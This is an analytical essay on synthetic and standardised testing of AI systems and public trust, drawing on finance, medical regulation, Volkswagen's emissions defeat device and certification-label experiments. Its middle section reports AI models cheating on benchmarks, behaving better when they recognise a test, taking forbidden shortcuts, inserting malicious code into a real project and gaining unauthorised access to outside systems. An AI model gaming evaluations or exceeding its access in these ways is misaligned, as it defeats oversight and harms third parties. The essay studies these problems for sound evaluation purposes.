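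The agency has explored some of these questions with companies in a programme called AI Airlock. One project, described in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, examined how Philips could generate, assess and validate synthetic data for a product called AutoImpression. In a second phase, companies ran virtual and real-world tests of their own products with advice from the regulator. The MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026) presents the results as the companies' own views rather than agency policy. By late 2026 the MHRA had datasets, expert advice and practical trials, but these documents did not amount to a formal standard for synthetic tests.

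### Synthetic customers

Banks use machine learning to decide who gets a loan and to detect fraud. They have strong reasons to want artificial data, because customer records are private and confirmed fraud is rare. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, set up a Synthetic Data Expert Group in 2023 with members from industry, universities and other regulators.

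The group's first report, *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024), treats system testing and model validation as one of three main uses, alongside improving training data and sharing data. One of its examples, as summarised by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, is generating transaction sequences for fraud-detection models. The FCA is also working with the Alan Turing Institute and two companies to explore using synthetic data to develop and evaluate anti-money-laundering systems.

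Synthetic tests can provide information about money-laundering detection that a bank lacks even with millions of real records. Suppose a bank's system flags 300 real launderers. The bank can't calculate what share it caught, because it doesn't know how many it missed. If a tester instead plants 500 launderers in artificial data and the system finds 400, its detection rate on that data is 80%. M-SYNTH has a similar advantage, since its builders know exactly where every mass is. But the 80% applies only to the schemes the tester planted. Real launderers may use others, and they have a reason to choose ones the bank can't detect.

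The group's second and last report, *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), concerns governance. The group found no specific framework for synthetic data, so it recommends building on the rules banks already follow for managing model risk. Under these rules, a bank validates each model, manages its limitations and makes somebody accountable for its results. For synthetic data, the group suggests stating the purpose and limits at the start, documenting assumptions and trade-offs, tracking versions and monitoring results.

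These suggestions suit a synthetic test well if the bank applies them to the generator as well as to the model being tested. A bank that validated its fraud model on artificial transactions, but didn't validate the generator that produced them, would only have moved the uncertainty from the model to the generator. However, the report is explicitly neither guidance nor a statement of the FCA's views, and it doesn't set a common test. In a 2022 FCA consultation, 31% of respondents called for the regulator to produce guidelines, standards or governance frameworks.

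### Bank stress tests

Finance has a standardised simulated test, the supervisory stress test, although it applies to whole banks rather than machine learning models. An authority invents a severe recession and estimates how much each bank would lose in it. All the banks face the same scenario, and the authority usually publishes each bank's results.

The main result is a bank's capital, the money that can absorb losses, as a share of its risk-weighted assets. In a simplified example, a bank has £12 billion of capital and £100 billion of such assets. During the imagined recession it earns £4 billion and loses £9 billion on bad loans, so its ratio becomes

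$$\frac{12 + 4 - 9}{100} = 7\%.$$

The bank passes if the minimum is 4.5%. If the loss model is too optimistic and the bank would really lose £12 billion, its ratio would be 4% and it should have failed. The error changes the verdict only because the result is close to the limit, as in the braking example.

The American stress test of 2009 is the best-known example of such a test restoring confidence. During the financial crisis, supervisors tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and announced that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, economists then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied how share prices responded. They found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and that banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls lost value. The test therefore gave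 investors new information, which they used to distinguish between banks rather than simply feeling reassured.

The test's own effect on the panic is harder to isolate, because the US Treasury had promised to provide capital to any of these banks that couldn't raise it privately. That promise would have reassured investors even if the test had been poor. A synthetic test of a hospital model comes with no such promise.

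The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed Europe's bank stress test in July 2011, then needed a government rescue in October. The test result was accurate about Dexia's capital, but the test didn't assess whether banks could renew their short-term borrowing, which was Dexia's immediate problem.

An older American test shows the risk of leaving a standard unchanged. Before 2008, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to hold enough capital to survive a simulated housing slump. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that this rule failed mainly because the regulator never updated the model's parameters while the rule was in force, and because the assumed fall in house prices was too mild. The test therefore greatly underestimated the losses that followed.

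These cases support part of the 2023 proposal because they show that a common simulated test can give outsiders useful information, but they also show that publishing the procedure doesn't make its assumptions right. Stress tests are hard to validate because severe recessions are rare and never follow the scenario exactly. In 2020, American unemployment rose well above the 10% peak assumed in that year's original test, but government support protected many borrowers, so the banks' actual losses were a poor check on the predictions.

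### How the two fields differ

Breast X-rays are easier to simulate than whole patient records. The physics of X-rays is well understood, and statistical models of breast anatomy can draw on measurements of real tissue. A patient record also depends on which tests doctors order and how staff code the results. Bank customers are even harder to simulate in some respects. A borrower may take on more debt after getting a loan, and a criminal may change tactics after a bank blocks a payment. No basic law determines how either will behave, so developers have less to base a simulator on where data are missing.

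The fields also differ in how soon real outcomes can correct a simulation. A biopsy may confirm a suspected cancer within weeks, although a missed one can take years to appear. The hospital must wait a year to check its mortality model. Customers often notice card fraud quickly, but a bank may never learn about successful money laundering. If a lender predicts defaults within two years and replaces its model every year, it will always retire a loan model before it has the real results.

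Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have defaulted. Suppose a lender accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and later learns how many of them default. If 10% of the 300 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the lender wrongly refused 270 people; if 30% would have, it wrongly refused 210. The true rate can't be determined from the lender's records or from a generator trained only on accepted customers. 3S Testing did well on British cancer patients partly because it could use some British data, whereas a lender may have no outcomes for the applicants it rejected.

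An AI model's errors can harm people other than those who test it. When a model misses a cancer, the patient suffers most, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it has a direct interest in predicting defaults accurately. It loses much less when it wrongly refuses an applicant, who may lose the chance to buy a home. A lender that chose its own tests would probably look harder for missed defaults than for wrongful refusals.

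A lender can check for the second type without a simulator by lending to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom the model would reject and seeing how many repay. If 30% default, the standard error is under 5 percentage points, which is enough to rule out a default rate of 10%. If each failed loan loses £2,000, the experiment would cost about £60,000 before counting interest from the other loans. That may be a reasonable price for real evidence, provided the lender doesn't push people into debts they can't afford. Developers can't run a similar experiment on radiation dose in mammography, because giving healthy women repeated X-rays to test software would expose them to a risk that compensation couldn't undo.

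## Systems that learn or recognise the test

Once a test becomes standard, developers know about it in advance, and a buyer may learn less from a good result. Developers can tune a product to the published test cases. A product can also detect test conditions and behave differently under them, and a model can infer from a scenario's content that somebody made it up. The second half of the argument's fourth premise, that a test keeps its value once it is standard, depends on how well testers can deal with these three problems.

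### Tuning to published cases

Carmakers improved the driver's side of their cars when insurers tested only that side. Developers can likewise fit a machine learning model to its test, even without intending to cheat. Suppose a standards body publishes a fixed set of 2,000 synthetic patients, and a developer tries 100 versions of a model on it, each with a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is 0.9 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 2.5 standard errors too high, or 82.2%, but it will still be right for only 80% of new patients. Versions of the same model usually share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. Training a model on the test cases can inflate its score much more.

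Some evidence suggests that repeated use makes public tests less unreliable than this implies. Researchers had compared image classifiers for years on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. If tuning to the original test had caused the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, and they didn't. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs. So a public test may still show which model is better, for example to a hospital choosing between two, even after the test's scores have stopped being a good guide to accuracy on new data.

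Language models can also exploit a published test while taking it. *BrowseComp* tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the test's answers online and decrypt them instead of solving the problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found some form of cheating in all its tests of model capabilities. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the task.

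The hospital's mortality model can't do any of this, and tuning by its developer is the only one of the three problems it faces. The model is a fixed function that turns a row of numbers into a risk, so for a given record $x$ it returns the same $f(x)$ whether $x$ describes a patient or a test case. No column marks the record as a test, and nothing in the model's training rewarded it for treating tests differently. It may still do better on synthetic patients than on real ones because of the reality gap, which a more accurate generator would reduce. A dishonest vendor could also cheat as Volkswagen did, by adding separate software that recognises test records and changes the answers.

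### The Volkswagen emissions tests

In the official US emissions test, a driver follows a published pattern of speeds while the car stands on rollers in a laboratory, so the wheels turn but nobody steers. Volkswagen's engine software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road, it made them less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

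The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The results, published in 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the California air regulator's laboratory. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but further tests still found high emissions. In September 2015 the company admitted that its cars contained software that recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

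The engineers found the discrepancy by measuring the same cars in the laboratory and on the road, without reading any of the software, but their measurements couldn't explain it. Road emissions can also exceed laboratory emissions because a carmaker has optimised the engine for the gentle acceleration and mild temperatures of the official test, even if the car doesn't detect the test. Regulators had to investigate further to establish that Volkswagen had done something worse by programming its cars to detect it.

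The European Union was already preparing road tests when the scandal broke, and made them compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. Portable equipment measures the car's emissions during 90 to 120 minutes of driving on public roads, with roughly equal distances in town, in the country and on the motorway. At first, cars could emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. The EU later tightened this allowance.

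A road test is less repeatable than a laboratory test, because traffic, weather and the driver all affect the result, but it measures emissions closer to what people breathe. Carmakers still have an incentive to tune their cars for the test, since the rules set ranges for conditions such as temperature and altitude. However, those ranges cover much more of normal driving than a single pattern of speeds does.

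### Simulated workplaces and conversations

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the emissions test. A general-purpose language model may recognise a test without anyone planning it, because the huge amount of text it learned from includes descriptions of how researchers test AI models.

Such models can do so many things that a table of test records isn't enough to test them. To test an *agent*, a model that acts through software tools, testers often build a simulated workplace with an inbox, files and a task. Another model may play the colleagues and customers, and a third may grade the result. In a *honeypot*, the tester adds a temptation, such as an easy way to cheat, and checks whether the agent takes it. In simulated conversations, a model or a script plays the user.

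Unrealistic details can make these tests misleading. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent will read a confidential file that it doesn't need. The simulated company has four employees, every email mentions the file, and the first message contains its password. If the agent leaves the file alone, it may be respecting the company's rules or responding to signs that the situation is artificial. The tester wants to predict what agents do in real companies, where those signs are absent. A crude picture of a pedestrian can similarly change what a car's software detects, but a language model agent may also respond to the purpose of the scene.

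### How often models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become much more common. In behavioural audits, where testers try to provoke bad conduct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 10 to 15% of the time, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. In late 2026, AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

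Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but its definition is narrower than AISI's. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test *and* that this influenced a concrete choice. On the same measure, the figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A model that wonders whether it is being tested but carries on as usual would count towards AISI's figure but not Anthropic's.

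Evaluation awareness isn't limited to one developer's models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found it in several Chinese models, with a score of 60% for Kimi K2.6. Published figures may also be too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

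These percentages don't show how wrong the test results are. A model that behaves identically in tests and in use could have an awareness of 100% and still produce valid results. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

### What recognition does to a result

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a honeypot task, with and without a line in the instructions saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison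 covers a single environment. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its low rate in honeypots may not carry over to real work.

Two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they report that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and the correct objective moved them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

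For example, an agent installing software might encounter a warning. If it infers that the test measures persistence, it may ignore the warning and fail a test of caution. Such inferences could also explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed both that the benchmark was a test and that it measured behaviour. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the error depends on what the model infers about each test and can make the score too high or too low.

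The most worrying case is still a model that would misbehave in use but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, warns that evaluation awareness could undermine the value of the evidence from such tests. It had already encountered this problem when testing an early version of Opus 4.6. According to the system card (Anthropic's published safety report on the model), quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

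A made-up calculation shows how much evidence can disappear. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes the test 99% of the time, and an unsafe one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 2.2\%.$$

Now suppose an unsafe model recognises the test 90% of the time and always passes when it does. Its chance of passing rises to $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$, and the probability that the model is unsafe after a pass is

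$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.92}{0.1 \times 0.92 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 9.4\%.$$

The tester has learned almost nothing from the pass, but a failure would raise the probability from 10% to about 47%.

That asymmetry matters when a model misbehaves while apparently believing the situation is artificial, because a developer might then dismiss the result. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose developer was not involved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise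 testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the scene is simulated.

Testers' own mistakes are another reason for this advice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which the tester told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the simulation was connected to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

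Newer models did better than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic tested them, but the two organisations interpret the improvement differently. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict the same good scores, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Experts also disagree more generally about whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence, as AISI found when it interviewed 25 of them for the study behind *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

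### Building tests from real use

Taking a test's content from real use can make the test harder to recognise. In the method described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes identifying information and deletes the model's reply. The new model writes its own reply, and OpenAI estimates how often various kinds of unwanted behaviour occur. After release, OpenAI measures the same behaviour in real conversations and compares the two rates.

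When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional tests as tests. Predictions based on the simulated conversations were also fairly accurate. Across several releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be predicted as 15 or about 7. The largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, OpenAI found that simulation predicted both the direction of the change and the new rate substantially better than a set of deliberately challenging prompts did.

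This is stronger evidence than a low rate of evaluation awareness alone, because OpenAI checked its predictions against what happened. For GPT-5.4, it also registered its predictions for 20 types of behaviour in advance, so it couldn't adjust them afterwards.

Like other replay tests, the method keeps the earlier part of the conversation fixed, even though users may ask a more capable model for different things. It is also unlikely to find very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI still uses deliberately difficult tests to look for these failures.

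Agents are harder to test this way because their actions affect files and websites. OpenAI had another language model imitate the responses of the agents' tools, and used a separate program to try to tell simulated runs from real ones. At first the simulated runs passed as real in 11.6% of comparisons. When the imitating model had access to the original files and to records of earlier tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%. A rate of 50% would mean that the program couldn't tell the difference.

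Real conversations are private, so this kind of test is difficult for outsiders to repeat. When OpenAI tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent tester could therefore get a useful estimate, though less accurate than the developer's.

### Secret, random and public cases

Secret test cases protect against tuning, and comparing them with public cases can also reveal it. Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 published cases right but only 85% of 1,000 secret cases drawn in the same way. The standard error of the difference is

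$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 5 points.

But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the test. If the synthetic 90-year-old patients in a secret test resemble 60-year-olds, doctors outside the testing body can't notice. A developer whose model fails can't check whether the expected answers were wrong, and the public can't tell whether the testers treated every company alike. Secrecy also doesn't stop a language model from recognising a contrived scenario, since the model can do so from the content alone.

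Random generation avoids much of this conflict. An authority could publish the program that generates the cases, wait until the developer has submitted a final model, and then draw the random number that determines the cases. Publishing that number afterwards would let anyone regenerate the test and check the result. The developer can't prepare for particular cases, although it can still tune the model to the generator. For example, if the generator links death too closely to kidney function, a model that relies too much on kidney function will do well on every new sample. The authority would need to update the generator and check the scores against real patients from time to time.

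Having the authority run the test also helps, as in the confirmatory tests of automated cars, because the developer then can't discard bad results. This alone wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen, whose cars passed in the regulator's own laboratory, so the authority also has to vary the conditions that a product could use to recognise the test.

When test cases must stay private, an independent group can inspect them on the developer's premises. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes one such arrangement, in which staff from Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well its internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, and will publish their findings. Outsiders would still depend on Transluce's judgement and on OpenAI giving Transluce's staff enough access.

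Monitoring after release can show that a test has stopped working, whether the cause is tuning, detection or inference. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Monitoring comes too late for the first people a failure harms, and it misses failures that nobody notices. A standard could still require developers to publish the failure rate they predict before release and the rate they measure afterwards. Outsiders could then judge how well the test predicts failures in real use, even without seeing its cases.

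## Whether tests produce public trust

The argument's fifth premise is that public evidence of reliability leads people to accept models and gives them good reason to do so. Outsiders who could compare predicted failure rates with measured ones would know how far to rely on a test. But they might never look at the figures, or might look and not change their minds.

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People give or withhold trust, while trustworthiness means deserving it, which for a model means working as claimed under the conditions of its use. Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children at risk of measles. O'Neill concludes that audits which encourage trust in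 the untrustworthy are "not worth having".

Trust also differs from *acceptance*, which is approval of a system's use, and from use itself. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries in the winter of 2024–25. While 66% used AI regularly, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. Hospital patients may not know that a model has assessed them, so a lack of complaints wouldn't show that they accept its use.

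### From a test result to trust

For synthetic tests to produce well-founded trust, four things have to happen:

1. The tests lead developers to improve their models, or buyers to reject bad ones.
2. Somebody publishes the results.
3. The public, or people acting for it, understand the results and believe them.
4. Trust rises for models that work and falls for models that don't.

Tests can improve products, as the insurers' crash test did, but developers can also tune a product to the test or cheat, as Volkswagen did. Publication can fail because developers control most of the information. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that developers may be tempted to misrepresent performance, and that outsiders' limited access to the systems makes this easier. Companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security to justify restricting access.

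Even when test results are public, patients may not understand them. Few could interpret a graph of a model's accuracy against the average age of a population. O'Neill compares such material to medical consent forms, which protect doctors from liability but are often too hard for patients to follow. She thinks doctors might earn more trust with a simpler, honest account.

O'Neill also points out that accountability has two purposes, improving performance and helping the public decide whom to trust, and a system can achieve one without the other. Over the twenty or thirty years before her lecture, institutions faced more and more audits and targets while polls generally showed declining trust. She suggests that this form of accountability may be the wrong remedy. But the decline could have other causes, and if audits exposed bad performance, people would be right to trust institutions less.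 O'Neill considers polls about trust largely a distraction because they record attitudes without showing whether those attitudes are justified.

### What people say would reassure them

The Melbourne survey asked people whether various safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. KPMG (2025) reports that, on average, 83% said yes. These are the results for individual safeguards:

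| Safeguard | Would be more willing to trust |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Somebody monitors the system's accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| The system meets international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party gives assurance | 74% |

Most people want both monitoring and standards, but this is weak evidence in favour of standardised testing, because they were asked whether something desirable would help and had little reason to say no. Almost every safeguard scored between 82% and 86%, which suggests that respondents approved of safeguards in general rather than weighing one against another. KPMG also sells assurance services, so it benefits from the conclusion that assurance matters.

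People may not notice a new standard. In the same survey, about 83% of respondents didn't know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. A testing standard would be more obscure than a law, and might affect public trust only if a doctor, journalist or regulator drew attention to it.

### Experiments with certification labels

A label can tell people a test's outcome without their having to read the results. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, showed an existing Swiss label for digital services to 302 people, a sample matching the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated both, learned about the label, and then rated both again, assuming the AI had received it.

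| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The label raised trust most for high-stakes AI, but people still trusted labelled high-stakes AI less than unlabelled low-stakes AI. The increases may be exaggerated, because participants could easily see that only the label had changed and guess what the researchers expected. No comparison group gave two ratings without seeing a label. The foundation that owns the label paid a small part of the study's costs but had no role in the research.

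Auditors award this label based on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Reliability here includes matters such as keeping a service running, but the label doesn't state how often the AI is right. In separate interviews with 12 people, some noticed this gap and worried that the label could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 understood "fair user interaction" as the label defines it, so people can respond to a label while misunderstanding what it certifies.

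de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used a stronger design in which chance determined who saw a label. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to assess applications. In an experiment with 128 people, a simple label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, and the stated intention to use it by 1.10 points. In another with 232 people, the same label raised trust in its competence by 2.06 points. Both groups were convenience samples recruited mainly through social media, and such different results leave the size of the effect uncertain.

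The larger experiment also tested a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI, such as fairness. This label raised trust in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points. Participants had no data on MyJob's performance in any version, so the increase came from the label's wording.

Whether a label *should* raise trust depends on how auditors award it. In a made-up market, 70% of models are reliable. Auditors give the label to 95% of the reliable models that apply and 20% of the unreliable ones, and both kinds of developer are equally likely to apply. The probability that a labelled model is reliable is then

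$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 92\%.$$

If the auditors also approved 95% of the unreliable models, the probability would stay at 70%, and the label should have no effect on trust. The participants couldn't know which kind of auditor had issued the label. Their increased trust therefore shows that labels can persuade people, but not that people can tell a label with strict requirements from a worthless one.

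In a third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a labelled system made people trust an unlabelled one less. Whether that loss of trust is justified depends on how many developers apply for the label. If only a fifth of developers in the hypothetical market apply, an unlabelled model still has a 66% probability of being reliable, and people should trust it nearly as much as before. If all developers have to apply, that probability falls to 13%. A voluntary label could therefore unfairly reduce trust in good models that nobody has audited.

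Some experiments found that labels work, but *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) reports that seals generally didn't change participants' trust in an AI system, although trust rose among those who trusted the issuing institution. Participants wanted verification most, even though they understood seals for it the least. For the hospital model, this suggests that the issuer's reputation could matter more to patients than the quality of the test.

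These experiments mostly measured what people said about systems they had never used. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, describes a newer experiment in which 644 people worked with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. Before using it, those who believed it was certified gave it an average trust rating of 3.53, compared with 3.19 for an uncertified system, and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, the system's performance was the strongest predictor of their trust. Poor performance disappointed people more when the system was certified, and this disappointment reduced their trust.

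This result is more hopeful for the premise, since trust moved towards the system's real performance. The certificate also helped participants follow correct advice from the unreliable system. But the participants apparently saw enough of the system's results to judge it. A doctor who uses the hospital's mortality model has to wait up to a year to learn whether each prediction was right, and may never see enough patients over 85 to notice a problem.

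### Self-driving cars and their record

Public trust in self-driving cars can be compared with a substantial safety record. The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers whether they would trust a self-driving car to carry them. In 2021, when there was much less evidence about safety than in 2025, 14% said they would. The share was 9% in early 2023 and 13% in early 2025. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the total distance driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver grew from about 1 million miles to more than 50 million, with far fewer serious crashes than expected for human drivers. In the 2025 survey, 61% said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

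Trust in self-driving cars therefore hasn't simply followed Waymo's safety record. The public may still be rational, because the survey asked about self-driving cars in general, and other companies' cars may be less safe. Similarly, O'Neill points out that someone may distrust bank managers as a group but trust a particular one. Most American drivers in early 2025 also lived where Waymo offered no service, so they had little reason to study its crash statistics.

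In the 2025 AAA survey, 53% said they wouldn't choose to ride in a robotaxi, but Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week that spring. Both figures can be true because Waymo's passengers were a small group who had chosen to try the service. Their willingness to ride doesn't show that they had read any safety evidence. A smooth ride may reassure a passenger, but by the $3/n$ rule, even 100 rides without a crash show only that the crash rate is probably below 3% per ride, and a rate close to 3% would be very dangerous.

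The UN hopes that its new rules for automated driving will increase consumers' confidence. Researchers could test this by surveying people before and after Regulation 185 takes effect, particularly if they told a random group about the regulation and compared its answers with those of people who weren't told. The group would need to be random because people who already trust automated cars might be more likely to read about the rules.

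### Doctors, patients and validation evidence

In an experiment published in 2023, Christopher Robertson and colleagues tested whether evidence of accuracy persuades patients. They asked 2,675 people in the United States to imagine choosing between a clinic that used AI for diagnosis and one with a human specialist. When a family doctor explained that the AI had proved more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing the AI clinic rose by 48%, which would raise a 45% share to about 55%.

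So evidence of reliability had a moderate effect, at least on a hypothetical choice. But the odds also rose by 25% when the doctor presented AI as the established choice, which isn't evidence of its accuracy. In both cases the patient heard the claim from a doctor, so the effect may depend on people's trust in doctors.

In an experiment published in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality. Compared with a trial of medium quality, a rigorous one tripled the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug, and a weak one reduced them by about a third. The doctors were also less willing to prescribe when a drug company had funded the trial, even if it was rigorous.

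The doctors' willingness rose with the quality of the evidence, as the premise requires. They might not respond the same way to a synthetic test, because doctors learn to recognise a well-run drug trial but are not similarly trained to judge a generator of synthetic patients. The effect of funding also suggests that they would give less weight to tests run by a model's developer.

Doctors' stated opinions can differ from their behaviour. Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong, and told them that the advice came from either an AI system or a human expert. The radiologists among them rated the same advice as worse when they thought it came from AI. But wrong advice made doctors' diagnoses less accurate whether they thought it came from AI or a human, which a survey of their opinions would not have shown.

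For the hospital, the most useful experiment would randomly vary what doctors learn about a model's validation and measure how often they follow its correct and incorrect predictions. If doctors' trust follows the model's reliability, their use of correct predictions should increase more than their use of incorrect ones.

### What people think of simulated evidence

The experiments by Scharowski, de Almeida and their colleagues don't test whether people care if an auditor used real or simulated cases. The UK Statistics Authority says in its guidance on synthetic data that there is little research on how the public views such data or how well people understand them. It expects acceptance to be harder to win than for more traditional statistical methods. The guidance covers synthetic data for research and statistics, and doesn't discuss how people view simulated tests of AI.

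Direct evidence for this part of the premise therefore seems to be missing, and testing on synthetic patients could either raise or lower trust. Some patients might dismiss tests on "fake" people, even when the results are accurate. Others might be more impressed by a figure based on 5,000 synthetic patients aged over 85 than by one based on 20 real ones, even though the generator learned from those same 20.

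Researchers could find out fairly cheaply whether people's trust in a test result depends on the data behind it. They could show three groups the same result, telling one that it came from real patients, another that it came from synthetic patients, and the third that it came from synthetic patients whose results had been checked against real ones. Trust ratings in de Almeida and colleagues' first experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so about 300 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two groups. If the researchers also varied the quality of the check, they could see whether it affected trust.

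### Institutions that can punish failure

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, dispute that the public would base its trust on technical evidence. They point out that most people don't choose the AI systems that banks, employers and hospitals apply to them, and often don't know these systems are being used. Nobody can assess every system they encounter, so, they argue, people judge AI as a whole by whether the institutions around it seem able to keep it trustworthy.

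Knowles and Richards argue that trust depends on visible rules and on somebody with the power to enforce them. If companies break the rules without consequences, the rules lose their authority, however much documentation the companies publish. They also argue that explaining a system's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that people need to understand the system to be safe. They would rather authorities publicly withdrew harmful systems and explained how auditors identify them.

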